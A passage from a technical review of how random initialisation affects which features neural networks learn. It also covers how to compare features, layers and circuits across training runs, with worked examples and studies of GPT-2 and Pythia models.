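Both strengths stop changing when the error reaches zero, and 1/b − 1/a stays constant throughout training, so we can work out their final values. In every row of the table, a starts 10% larger than b.

| Starting values of a and b | Final a, relative to its start | Final b, relative to its start | Share of the learned output from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | 1.0001 | 1.0001 | 59% |
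| 1.1 and 1 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 60% |
| 0.11 and 0.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 | 87% |
| 0.011 and 0.01 | 91 | 9.9 | 99.9% |

When one feature starts 10% larger than the other and both starting values are large, the network reaches the target before either feature has changed noticeably, and both contribute. With the same 10% difference but small starting values, the features have to grow a great deal before the error disappears, which gives the larger one time to become much larger than the other.

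Researchers call the first situation the kernel or lazy regime. The network behaves approximately like a linear model on a fixed set of features, and training changes only the weight on each feature. Edelman and colleagues note that such a network needs on the order of nᵏ examples to learn sparse parity with low error, regardless of its width or training time. In the second situation, called the feature-learning or rich regime, the hidden neurons adapt to the task.

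The final features depend on the seed in both regimes. In the lazy regime, each neuron keeps roughly the random weights it started with, so the seed determines almost everything about it. The network's output can still be similar from run to run, because the differences average out over many random features. In the rich regime, the task determines which features are useful, and the seed helps to select among them. A clean cosine in a neuron is a feature that training produced, whereas a neuron in a strongly lazy network would show mostly its initial random weights.

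The size of a network's initial weights doesn't alone determine which regime it ends up in. Ding and colleagues' embeddings started out large, but weight decay later removed most of their frequencies. Research cited by He and colleagues also describes grokking as a move from the lazy regime to the rich one during training.

### How early the outcome is settled

The table suggests that small differences at the start can become large ones, but it doesn't show when a real network stops being sensitive to them. Kwok and colleagues measured this by disturbing copies of ResNet-20, an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They compared the copies mainly by the loss barrier, the largest extra loss from blending the two sets of weights. For example, if the copies have losses of 0.12 and 0.14, their average loss is 0.13, so an equal blend with a loss of 1.13 has an extra loss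 of 1.00. They also measured how similar the copies' internal responses to 1,000 pictures were.

At the start of training, disturbances 0.01% the size of the initial weights led to large barriers. Changing one weight out of roughly a million was enough to separate the copies, even though the change was smaller than the noise from the hardware. Sensitivity dropped after 0.5% of training, or 125 steps, while the learning rate was still rising towards the full value it reached after 500 steps. Halfway through training, only disturbances as large as 10% of the initial weights produced any barrier. Earlier and larger disturbances also made the copies' internal activity less similar, so the copies differed in more than their outputs.

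The most stable variant tested was an eight-layer network that was twice as wide, with a similar number of weights. Making the rise in the learning rate ten times longer made this network more stable still, but disturbances at the very start of training still produced barriers. This fits the idea that width reduces the influence of the seed, although depth also changed and may be the real cause. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix report opposite results for both.

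Networks that started from pretrained weights were far more stable than those that started from random ones, but more pretraining did not always help. When Kwok and colleagues trained the language model BERT further on five tasks, the version with 2 million steps of pretraining produced larger barriers on two of them than the versions with 20,000 and 200,000 steps.

If changing one weight in a million can change the outcome, nobody could predict the whole result by inspecting the initial weights, but some of it may still be predictable. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, frequencies that started stronger survived more often. A frequency's strength depends on many weights together, so changing one hardly affects it.

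Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) saw a similar mixture of stability and change in *Seeing is Believing*. They assigned each neuron a position in space and penalised every connection according to its length and strength. This produced sparse networks that people can read from a diagram. One such network, trained to add modulo 59, had three modules. In two of them the numbers lay on a circle, and in the third they formed a three-dimensional bow tie. Removing any one module reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

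Liu and colleagues then repeated the training from the same seed but added a little noise to the initial weights. Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 noticeably changed the connections between the second layer and the output, but most of the modules stayed in the same positions. With entirely new seeds, the arrangement of the modules varied more. The number of modules was usually odd, which the team took as support for their idea that the modules vote on the answer. Groups of three neurons that fed a single neuron in the next layer also recurred. The team judged all this from the diagrams, so the results suggest which parts are stable but don't measure how stable they are.

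### Wide networks that keep few features

The coverage formula counts independent choices, which may be far fewer than the network's neurons. Ding and colleagues' networks had hidden layers of 100 neurons but kept only three to five of the 29 frequencies available with p = 59. If each neuron's frequency had been chosen independently, a layer would have covered about 28 of them.

Ding and colleagues' network differs from He and colleagues' mainly in its inputs. He and colleagues' neurons received one-hot inputs, so each had its own weight for each number and could develop its own frequency. Ding and colleagues' neurons all received the numbers through the same trainable embedding. Once weight decay has removed a frequency from the embedding, no neuron can get it from there, so there are about four choices of frequency instead of 100. If those four were random, a frequency found in one run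 would have only a 4/29 (14%) chance of reappearing in the next. Adding hidden neurons would barely change that chance unless it also changed how many frequencies survive in the embedding.

Other penalties can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues' penalty on connections left a network with three modules, although it had enough neurons for many more. In networks like these, the training settings largely determine how many features remain, and the seed has more influence on which ones.

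### Larger networks with more to choose from

The number of equally useful features can also grow with the network. For m neurons and K such features, when K is large, the chance that a network contains a given feature is close to 1 − exp(−m/K), which depends on the ratio of neurons to features. A network with 1,000 neurons and 10,000 equally useful features would contain any given one only 9.5% of the time, compared with 61% for 10 neurons and 11 features, so the larger network would be much less reproducible from run to run. To have a 99% chance of containing every feature, a network would need about 74 neurons for 11 features, but about 138,000 for 10,000.

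Language has far more possible features than modular addition, and a larger model can represent rarer ones, so making a model larger doesn't guarantee that its features will agree better across seeds. Researchers face the same question when they enlarge the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activity into many separate features.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the probabilities that language models of different sizes gave each token (a word or part of a word) varied between seeds. At first, all the models gave nearly uniform predictions. The predictions from different seeds then quickly became more alike before moving sharply apart. Later they slowly came back together, faster in larger models, but the smaller models never reconverged.

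This supports the rule that small networks depend more on their seed for outputs, though not necessarily for features. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that predictions agreed sooner and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words. Perhaps every model learns the common patterns, while a model of limited size learns only some of the rare ones and the seed influences which, but their comparison of outputs can't confirm this.

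### Small networks with one good solution

A small network can also be highly reproducible if the task has only one good solution. Suppose a network with a single hidden neuron, a·ReLU(w·x + b), has to learn the function ReLU(x) for inputs between −1 and 1. It matches this function exactly only if w is positive, b = 0 and a·w = 1. All successful runs therefore learn the same feature, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't change the network's output.

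Having only one solution here makes the successful runs agree, but the seed can still determine whether a run succeeds. If the network starts with w = 0.3 and b = −0.5, the neuron's input is negative for every x in the range, so it never becomes active and receives no training signal. With w and b drawn evenly between −1 and 1, a quarter of starts have this problem.

Many tasks lie between these extremes, allowing alternatives in some parts but not in others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that recurrent networks, whose neurons feed their activity back into the network, reached several different internal structures on the same task. But the neurons behind the θ rhythm were relatively independent of the rest, and this largely held across runs. So a network can be reproducible in one part and variable in another, which a single score for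 the seed's influence would hide.

### When the initial weights dominate

The initial weights most affect which features a network learns when several features would work equally well and training makes too few independent selections among them to include most. Small networks often meet the second condition because they have few neurons, but a wide network can also meet it if a shared embedding or a strong penalty limits the number of independent selections.

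For the seed to matter, the data must also not strongly favor one feature. If one feature has a much stronger signal in the input, the network may learn it from almost any ordinary initialization, as happened with the strongest of three cosines in addition modulo 20. When the signals are equally strong, even a small difference in the initial weights can determine which feature the network learns, provided that the features grow substantially during training.

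That small difference matters only if the other sources of randomness don't erase it. A feature with a 10% lead may lose it if the first batches of data happen to strengthen another feature more, and the seed for the data order then matters as much as the seed for the initial weights. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that most of these changes happen very early in training. In Edelman and colleagues' retraining experiment, however, the five selected neurons did well with new seeds for the rest of training, so their initial advantage was large enough to last.

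These conditions are hard to check in advance outside toy tasks, because nobody knows how many alternatives there are. One hundred neurons are more than enough for 11 alternatives and far too few for 10,000, but a researcher can't tell from the network's size alone which case applies.

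## How to compare the features of two runs

Measuring how much the seed matters for a real task requires training several networks and comparing them. Li, Yosinski and colleagues began this line of work in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers from different initial weights, which reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and tried to find each neuron of one network in another. They used the term "convergent learning" for separate networks learning the same features. Whether two runs converge in this sense depends a good deal on the method of comparison.

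### Matching one feature at a time

To match individual features, a researcher describes each feature by a list of numbers, computes the similarity between every feature in one run and every feature in the other, and pairs them up. The match rate is the share of features in one run that are paired with a feature in the other at a similarity above a threshold.

The list of numbers can be a direction or an activation pattern. Directions are comparable only if both runs describe them in the same space. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model share that model's activation space, and the first layers of two networks share an input space. Deeper inside two separately trained networks, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so their directions can't be compared directly. The usual solution is to feed both networks the same inputs and compare the neurons' activation patterns. Li and colleagues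 used the correlation between two neurons' responses over a large set of test pictures. Correlation ignores differences in scale.

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each neuron's average. A common threshold is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees.

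The result can depend on whether we ignore the sign of the similarity. Consider the two XOR networks from the beginning, B, which counts ones, and D, which counts zeros. On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the neurons in B output 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 0, 1, while those in D output 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0. Every correlation between a neuron in B and one in D is negative, so no neuron has a match. If we take absolute values instead, every neuron has a match of at least 0.82, and the match rate rises from 0% to 100%. We should keep the sign here, because a ReLU neuron that responds to ones computes a different feature from one that responds to zeros.

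### Nearest neighbours or one-to-one pairs

Suppose the similarities between three features in run A and three in run B are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in run A with the run B feature that has the highest value in its row. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and all three matches pass a threshold of 0.7. If we start from run B instead, only two of the three features have a match, because B2's highest value is 0.60, with A1. The match rate therefore depends on which run we start from, so a study should report both directions.

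One-to-one matching uses each feature once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every pairing. Turn each similarity into a cost by subtracting it from 1, then subtract the smallest cost in each row from that row, and the smallest remaining cost in each column from that column:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
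| A2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| A3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |

Every complete pairing uses each row and column exactly once, so these subtractions lower all totals by the same amount and can't change which pairing is best. A pairing made only of zeros must then be the best one. Here that pairing is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total similarity of 2.30. Larger tables usually need further rounds of subtraction before enough zeros appear.

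With the same threshold, one-to-one matching gives two matches out of three. It also splits up the best pair in the table, A1 and B1, by matching B1 with A2, which has no other good partner. A1 then seems to have no counterpart, although run B contains a nearly identical feature. Li and colleagues describe a case where this could happen in practice. If one network uses six neurons for faces and another uses five, the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated neuron. Nearest-neighbour matching has the opposite weakness, since it can hide that one run has several versions of a feature and the other has only one.

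The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching matters less when duplicates are rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used nearest neighbours on large sparse autoencoders, and switching to the Hungarian algorithm left the set of matched features about 98% the same. The threshold and the definition of a match can matter far more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. By nearest neighbours, 48% of the features had a partner with a similarity above 0.7. Only 1.7% passed a stricter test, which matched features one-to-one twice, once by the direction that detects the feature and once by the direction that writes it back. Both matchings had to choose the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7.

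Li and colleagues found no one-to-one match with a correlation above 0.5 for 17% of neurons in the first layer, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. When they matched neurons by mutual information, which picks up relationships that correlation misses, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same. The missing matches are hard to interpret because the other network may contain the same information spread differently across its neurons.

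### Same plane, different features

Modular addition, where each neuron's input weights form a single cosine, provides a clean example. Suppose run A has two neurons of the same frequency, with phases of 0 and 90 degrees, and run B has two of that frequency with phases of 45 and 135 degrees. If we use the neurons of run A as axes, the directions are

run A: (1, 0) and (0, 1)

run B: (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

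Each neuron in run B is an equal mixture of the two neurons in run A, apart from a sign, so the runs have no feature in common at a threshold of 0.9. But they do share a frequency, because both pairs of neurons span the same two-dimensional subspace. Any weighted sum of run A's two values can therefore also be computed from run B's.

To measure this, take perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each subspace, square the cosine between every direction in one and every direction in the other, add up the squares, and divide by the number of dimensions k:

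overlap = (1/k)·Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)²

In the example, the four squares are ½ each, so the overlap is 2/2 = 1. Two completely perpendicular subspaces have an overlap of 0.

Li and colleagues looked for shared subspaces by predicting each neuron in one network from a few neurons in another. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each neuron nearly as well as all of them did. They concluded that networks share small subspaces, but that their neurons represent different directions within those subspaces. In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even with all the neurons, and the team couldn't tell whether the features were unique to each network or the prediction method had failed.

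Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This fits the idea that training can settle on any directions in the plane, but not perfectly, because 20 random directions there would almost always include one within 46 degrees of any given feature. The learned features must have partly left the plane, or there must have been few of them.

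### Comparing whole layers

Other methods skip the pairing and compare whole layers. They put the activity of run A in a table X, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron, and that of run B in a table Y, then subtract each column's average.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair, with each sum uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own run, and so on. Averaging the squared correlations gives a summary score. Any invertible linear change to a layer, such as a rotation or a stretch along one direction, leaves this score unchanged.

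Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also ignores rotations and overall scale, but stretching one direction changes it. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a table. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron in one run and every neuron in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that this is the same as comparing inputs instead of neurons: compute how similar each pair of inputs looks to run A and to run B, then check how well the two lists agree. Mehrer and colleagues' comparison of distances between test pictures works in a similar way.

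For the XOR networks B and D, the numerator is 6.06 and the denominator 6.56, so CKA is 0.92. CCA gives a perfect 1, because for all inputs between 0 and 1 we can write D's neurons as mixtures of B's plus a constant:

ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂) = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

So the same two networks have no matching neurons, a CKA of 0.92 and a CCA score of 1. The layers contain the same information, but a researcher who labelled the neurons one by one would end up with different labels for each network.

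Kornblith and colleagues suggested a sanity check for such scores. For each layer of a network, the most similar layer in a copy trained from different initial weights should be the one in the same position. With ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while two versions of CCA found it 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. CCA did much better on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues also proved that a score cannot distinguish layers with at least as many neurons as there are input examples if it is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, because linear mixtures of the neurons can then fit any pattern.

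CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared about ten dimensions in the last hidden layer of their classifiers, which was also the number of picture categories. A feature that is rarely or weakly active hardly affects the score, so two runs can have a high CKA even if all their rare features differ.

A looser test counts how many of each input's k nearest neighbours are the same in both runs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a change that distorts all distances but keeps their order lowers CKA without changing the neighbours. Two networks can therefore pass one test and fail the other, which partly explains several published disagreements about whether networks converge.

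### Removing and exchanging features

None of these scores shows what a feature does to the output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders, networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers. For each feature in one sparse autoencoder and its Hungarian match in another, the test removes each feature separately from the encoder's activity and records how the encoder's output changes. If the two changes are δ and δ′, the error is

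error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over the pictures. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is exactly the error of a change in the right direction but half the right size. Depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the sparse autoencoder, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs did.

A high cosine was necessary but not sufficient. At one layer, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both the directions that detect the feature and those that write it had cosines above 0.7. The reason is simple arithmetic. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error equals

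1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures whether the features are active on the same parts of the pictures, and r is the ratio of their strengths. With c = 0.7 and otherwise identical activity, the error is 0.6. No choice of r gets it down to 0.25 unless c·ρ is at least 0.87, so a threshold of 0.7 is far too loose for predicting whether one feature can replace another.

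This shortcut correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs. For one of the exceptions, the error was 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, measured on pictures not used to select the pair. This happened because the later layers responded differently to two nearly equal changes.

Researchers can compare features across separately trained networks by removing a feature from each and comparing the effects on the outputs. This works because the outputs have the same meaning in each network, even though the networks don't share a space for their directions. The comparison can mislead if a network has a backup copy of the feature, since removing one copy may then do very little.

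Researchers can also replace features instead of removing them. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) replaces a feature with its match from another layer of the same language model and measures the effect on the model's prediction error. Model stitching is a cruder version that exchanges a whole layer. A small trained connection passes the early layers' activity from one network to the later layers of another, and the researcher checks whether the combined network still performs the task.

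Good performance after stitching is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that can be stitched together even though they rely on different visual cues, and calls the resulting similarity misleading. The XOR networks are a small example. The two equations above stitch B's hidden layer to D's output perfectly for inputs between 0 and 1. At (2, 2), however, the stitched network outputs −2, as B does, while D outputs 0. This is because the stitched network is algebraically equivalent to B. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that stitching often works in one direction and fails in the other, because one network has discarded information that the other kept. A fair test therefore has to stitch in both directions.

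### How much similarity to expect by chance

Any of these scores needs a baseline, the value it would have for unrelated runs. In high-dimensional spaces, cosines have a very low one. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Among F random directions, the largest cosine is about √(2 ln F) standard deviations from zero, so the best match should be about

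√(2 ln F / d).

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.16. The average absolute cosine of a single random pair is about 0.03, using the formula √(2/(πd)), which Jedryszek and Crook also use. A match at 0.7 in such a space is very unlikely to be luck.

The approximation is inaccurate in spaces with few dimensions, where chance matches are common. The table shows how often a random direction matches at least one of 20 other random directions when we ignore signs.

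| Dimensions | Match above 0.7 | Match above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically always | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 93% | 25% |
| 9 | 39% | 0.8% |
| 768 | practically never | practically never |

A toy autoencoder can store five features as arrows in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so any direction in the plane is within 36 degrees of an arrow and has a cosine similarity of at least 0.81 with it. If a cosine similarity above 0.7 counts as a match, any two of these pentagons count as identical, however they are rotated. If we also ignore signs, the worst possible match is 0.95.

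In a toy model, we know which feature each arrow stores, so a much better comparison is to check whether the overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ between named features match across runs. If each run's order is random among the 12 possible orders, two runs will have the same order only one time in 12, but the match rate by cosine would be 100% in all 12 cases.

Comparing activation patterns has the same problem in small networks, because the number of different inputs limits the number of dimensions. XOR has four inputs, and subtracting the average leaves three dimensions, so nearly every feature in one run will match some feature in the other. For modular addition, comparing frequencies is more informative. If two networks each keep four of 29 frequencies at random, they will more often than not share none, so sharing three would be remarkable.

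Subspaces and whole layers have their own baselines. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/d, which is 0.003 for planes in 768 dimensions but 0.67 for planes in three. For CCA, unrelated layers with p neurons each score about p/(n − 1) on n inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the baseline of CKA also rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Random activity in two layers of 500 neurons gives a CKA of about a third on 1,000 inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between runs approaches 1 as networks get wider. This fits the idea that width reduces the seed's influence, but a rising baseline could explain some of the increase.

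Gröger and colleagues recommend measuring the baseline by keeping run A as it is, shuffling the order of the inputs in run B so that the rows no longer correspond, and recomputing the score many times. The real score should be higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. The four inputs in the XOR example have only 24 possible orders, which give an average CKA of 0.38. A sixth of these orders reach 0.92 or more, so four inputs are too few to distinguish even a CKA of 0.92 from chance.

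If a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers, it must also take the best score from each shuffled run, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. After applying this correction, Gröger and colleagues found that CKA between vision and language models mostly stopped rising with model size. But Shi, Han and colleagues argue that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a real trend, and they still found a trend at fixed layers. For two runs of the same architecture, it is simpler to compare corresponding layers, which avoids the selection.

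### Which measure to use

| Measure | Use it to find out whether | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by direction | both runs contain nearly the same direction | when and how strongly each feature is active |
| Matching by activation pattern | two neurons respond to the same inputs | what later layers do with the response |
| Subspace overlap | two groups of features span the same subspace | which directions each run uses within it |
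| CCA | linear mixtures of one layer can reproduce the other | individual features and how strong they are |
| CKA | both runs find the same inputs similar | individual neurons and most weak or rare features |
| Removal or substitution | matched features have the same effect on the output | how the network computes them |
| Stitching | one run's later layers can use the other's activity | whether both runs normally use the same information |

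## How much findings about neurons, attention heads and circuits vary

Findings about language models often concern particular parts of one trained model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that neuron 945 in layer 23 of one copy of GPT-2 medium, an early language model, seems to adjust how certain the model is about the next word. In a copy trained from new initial weights, there is no reason for the neuron with that number to do the same thing, so it is more useful to check whether any other neuron does. This requires several models trained with the same recipe, which takes a lot of compute, so most of the evidence comes from a few published families of small models.

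### Classifiers of text and pictures

An early study of this kind looked at explanations of single predictions. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers with ten seeds each and ranked the words in each test input by their importance to the prediction. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two networks gave the same correct answer with high confidence while attending to completely different words. The study is sometimes relevant to claims about learned features, but it compares input words rather than neurons.

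Madhyastha and Jain measured importance using attention weights, gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. All three gave similar patterns. LIME uses random samples, so it can explain the same network differently twice, but attention weights and gradients are fixed for a given network and input. The similar patterns therefore suggest that the variation comes from the networks and not only from LIME's sampling. Averaging each network's weights over the steps of training made the networks more alike and cut the standard deviation of their performance by 72% on average.

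In image classifiers, changing the initial weights mainly changed the later layers. Mehrer and colleagues attribute the differences to training only loosely constraining how a network represents individual pictures within a category. A classifier has to represent cats very differently from cars, but the task doesn't specify which cats should have similar representations.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

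Gurnee and colleagues used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different initial weights. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the copies and correlated the activity of every neuron in the first copy with that of every neuron in the other four, keeping the best match in each. For a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them. If two copies shared only the same subspaces, these mixtures should match about as well as the real neurons do. The excess correlation of a neuron is

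excess = average over the other copies of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures).

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" classifies a neuron as universal if the average correlation with its best matches exceeds a baseline by more than 0.5, though it notes that no principled threshold exists. A neuron whose best matches average 0.85 against a baseline of 0.30 would qualify, but one that averages 0.70 against the same baseline would not, even though 0.70 is a common threshold for a match.

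In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified as universal, or 1.27% (the paper also gives 1.23%). The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is similar in size to GPT-2 small but from another family. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, which would fit the idea that larger models have more features to choose from. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has less than a third of GPT-2 small's share.

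These percentages don't measure the share of features that recurs. Many universal neurons were near duplicates of one another, including 105 that respond to the start of a text, so there are fewer distinct shared features than universal neurons. But a feature that both copies store as a mixture of neurons counts as missing even if the mixtures match perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what these networks do.

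The few universal neurons were easier to interpret than the rest. They were usually inactive but occasionally responded strongly, as one would expect if each detected one specific thing. Many responded to a single word or part of a word. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form, or a topic such as places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it.

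If a neuron had a good match in one copy, it usually had one in all of them. Among universal neurons, the best match in the most similar copy was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. So a second copy would be enough to identify most candidate universal neurons. A neuron's best match also tended to lie at a similar depth, so the second copy would show roughly where to look.

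The copies were much more alike when compared by how whole layers affected the output than when compared neuron by neuron. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of words, such as years, became common after about the middle of the network. Near the end, they were outnumbered by neurons that lower the probability of such a group. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

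*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at later stages. Removing them raised the models' error significantly, so the models rely on them. The other neurons may matter too, since a feature can be important in one model without having a matching neuron in another.

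### When attention heads appear, and where

The largest of these families is *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 new training runs to the existing Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. The runs also differ in the order of the training data, so differences between them can't be attributed to the initial weights alone. *PolyPythias* compares task performance, internal representations and how the weights develop, and concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. This conclusion is about training overall and doesn't establish whether a particular component has a counterpart in every run.

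Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked at one such component in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A 1-back head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that a head pays from token i to token j, its score on a text of n tokens is

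R = (1/(n − 1))·Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n.

Trott scored attention heads by how much they attend to the previous token, with a score of 1 for a head that always does. Trott computed the scores on English stories at 16 points in training and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

Strong 1-back attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in every size and seed. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variance in the highest score. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. On average, the curves correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes.

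Those correlations are weaker evidence of similarity between seeds than they seem, because any two curves that start flat and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Around the rise, each saved checkpoint also comes at least almost twice as many steps into training as the one before, so the checkpoints could miss a difference of hundreds of steps between two seeds. They would still have shown a seed in which the behaviour appeared ten times later, and there was none.

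The position of the heads varied considerably more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Agreement between model sizes was low even after Trott expressed each layer as a fraction of the model's depth, although middle layers tended to score highest. The results on position are also less secure than those on timing, because they changed when Trott used other definitions of 1-back attention, such as its ratio to the attention a token pays to itself, while the timing results stayed essentially the same.

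A head's number within its layer is as arbitrary as a hidden neuron's. Before testing a claim such as "head 6 of layer 4 copies names" on another seed, researchers should therefore restate it as "some head in layer 4 copies names." Trott proposes that components can also correspond in other ways, including in their function and their connections to other components, but did not test the heads' function. It is unknown whether these models depend equally on their 1-back heads.

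Timing can also vary between seeds in more complex cases. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how tokens relate to the components of a small language model during training. The maps from four seeds had very similar overall shapes, and each had a "fin" of spacing tokens. In the first two seeds, the fin formed as a group of tokens broke away from the main body, but in the other two it formed without this breakaway. The main text describes the first seed, and without the other three, the breakaway would have looked like a normal stage of development.

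### A search that changes its answer

Comparing circuits across seeds involves another difficulty, because a researcher has to find the circuits first. If two retrained models yield different ones, there are three possible reasons:

- retraining may have produced a model that works differently;
- the search method may be unstable, so that it would also return different circuits for the same model;
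- each model may contain several circuits that are good enough, with the search returning only one of them.

Researchers have to keep the model fixed to measure how unstable a circuit search is. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They tested EAP-IG, a method that treats a model as a graph whose nodes are heads and layers and whose edges are the information flowing between them. The method compares a prompt with a corrupted version of it. For example, the right continuation of "Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to" is "Sara". The corrupted version changes the name in the second sentence, which changes the answer.

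The most direct way to measure an edge's importance is to replace its activity on the clean prompt with its activity on the corrupted one, and see how much the output changes. Doing this separately for thousands of edges takes too long. EAP-IG instead estimates the effect as

score ≈ (corrupted activity − clean activity)·(average gradient),

where the gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes with the activity. Averaging it over several steps between the two prompts gives a better estimate when the response isn't a straight line. The method then keeps the edges with the largest scores, whatever their sign.

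Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on the same models with different data. In one test they resampled the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping). They also generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67, even though 80% of each circuit's edges are shared.

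| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Edges in common, if the circuits are equally large | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | about 72% | 0.440 |
| Fresh dataset | 0.790 | about 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | about 89% | 0.150 |

The circuit error is the share of prompts for which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. The averages cover three tasks, except in the last row, which leaves out subject–verb agreement because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for that task. The last row therefore isn't fully comparable with the others. Bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing fresh data, so it is odd that it caused so much more variation than fresh data did. The paper gives no clear reason for the gap.

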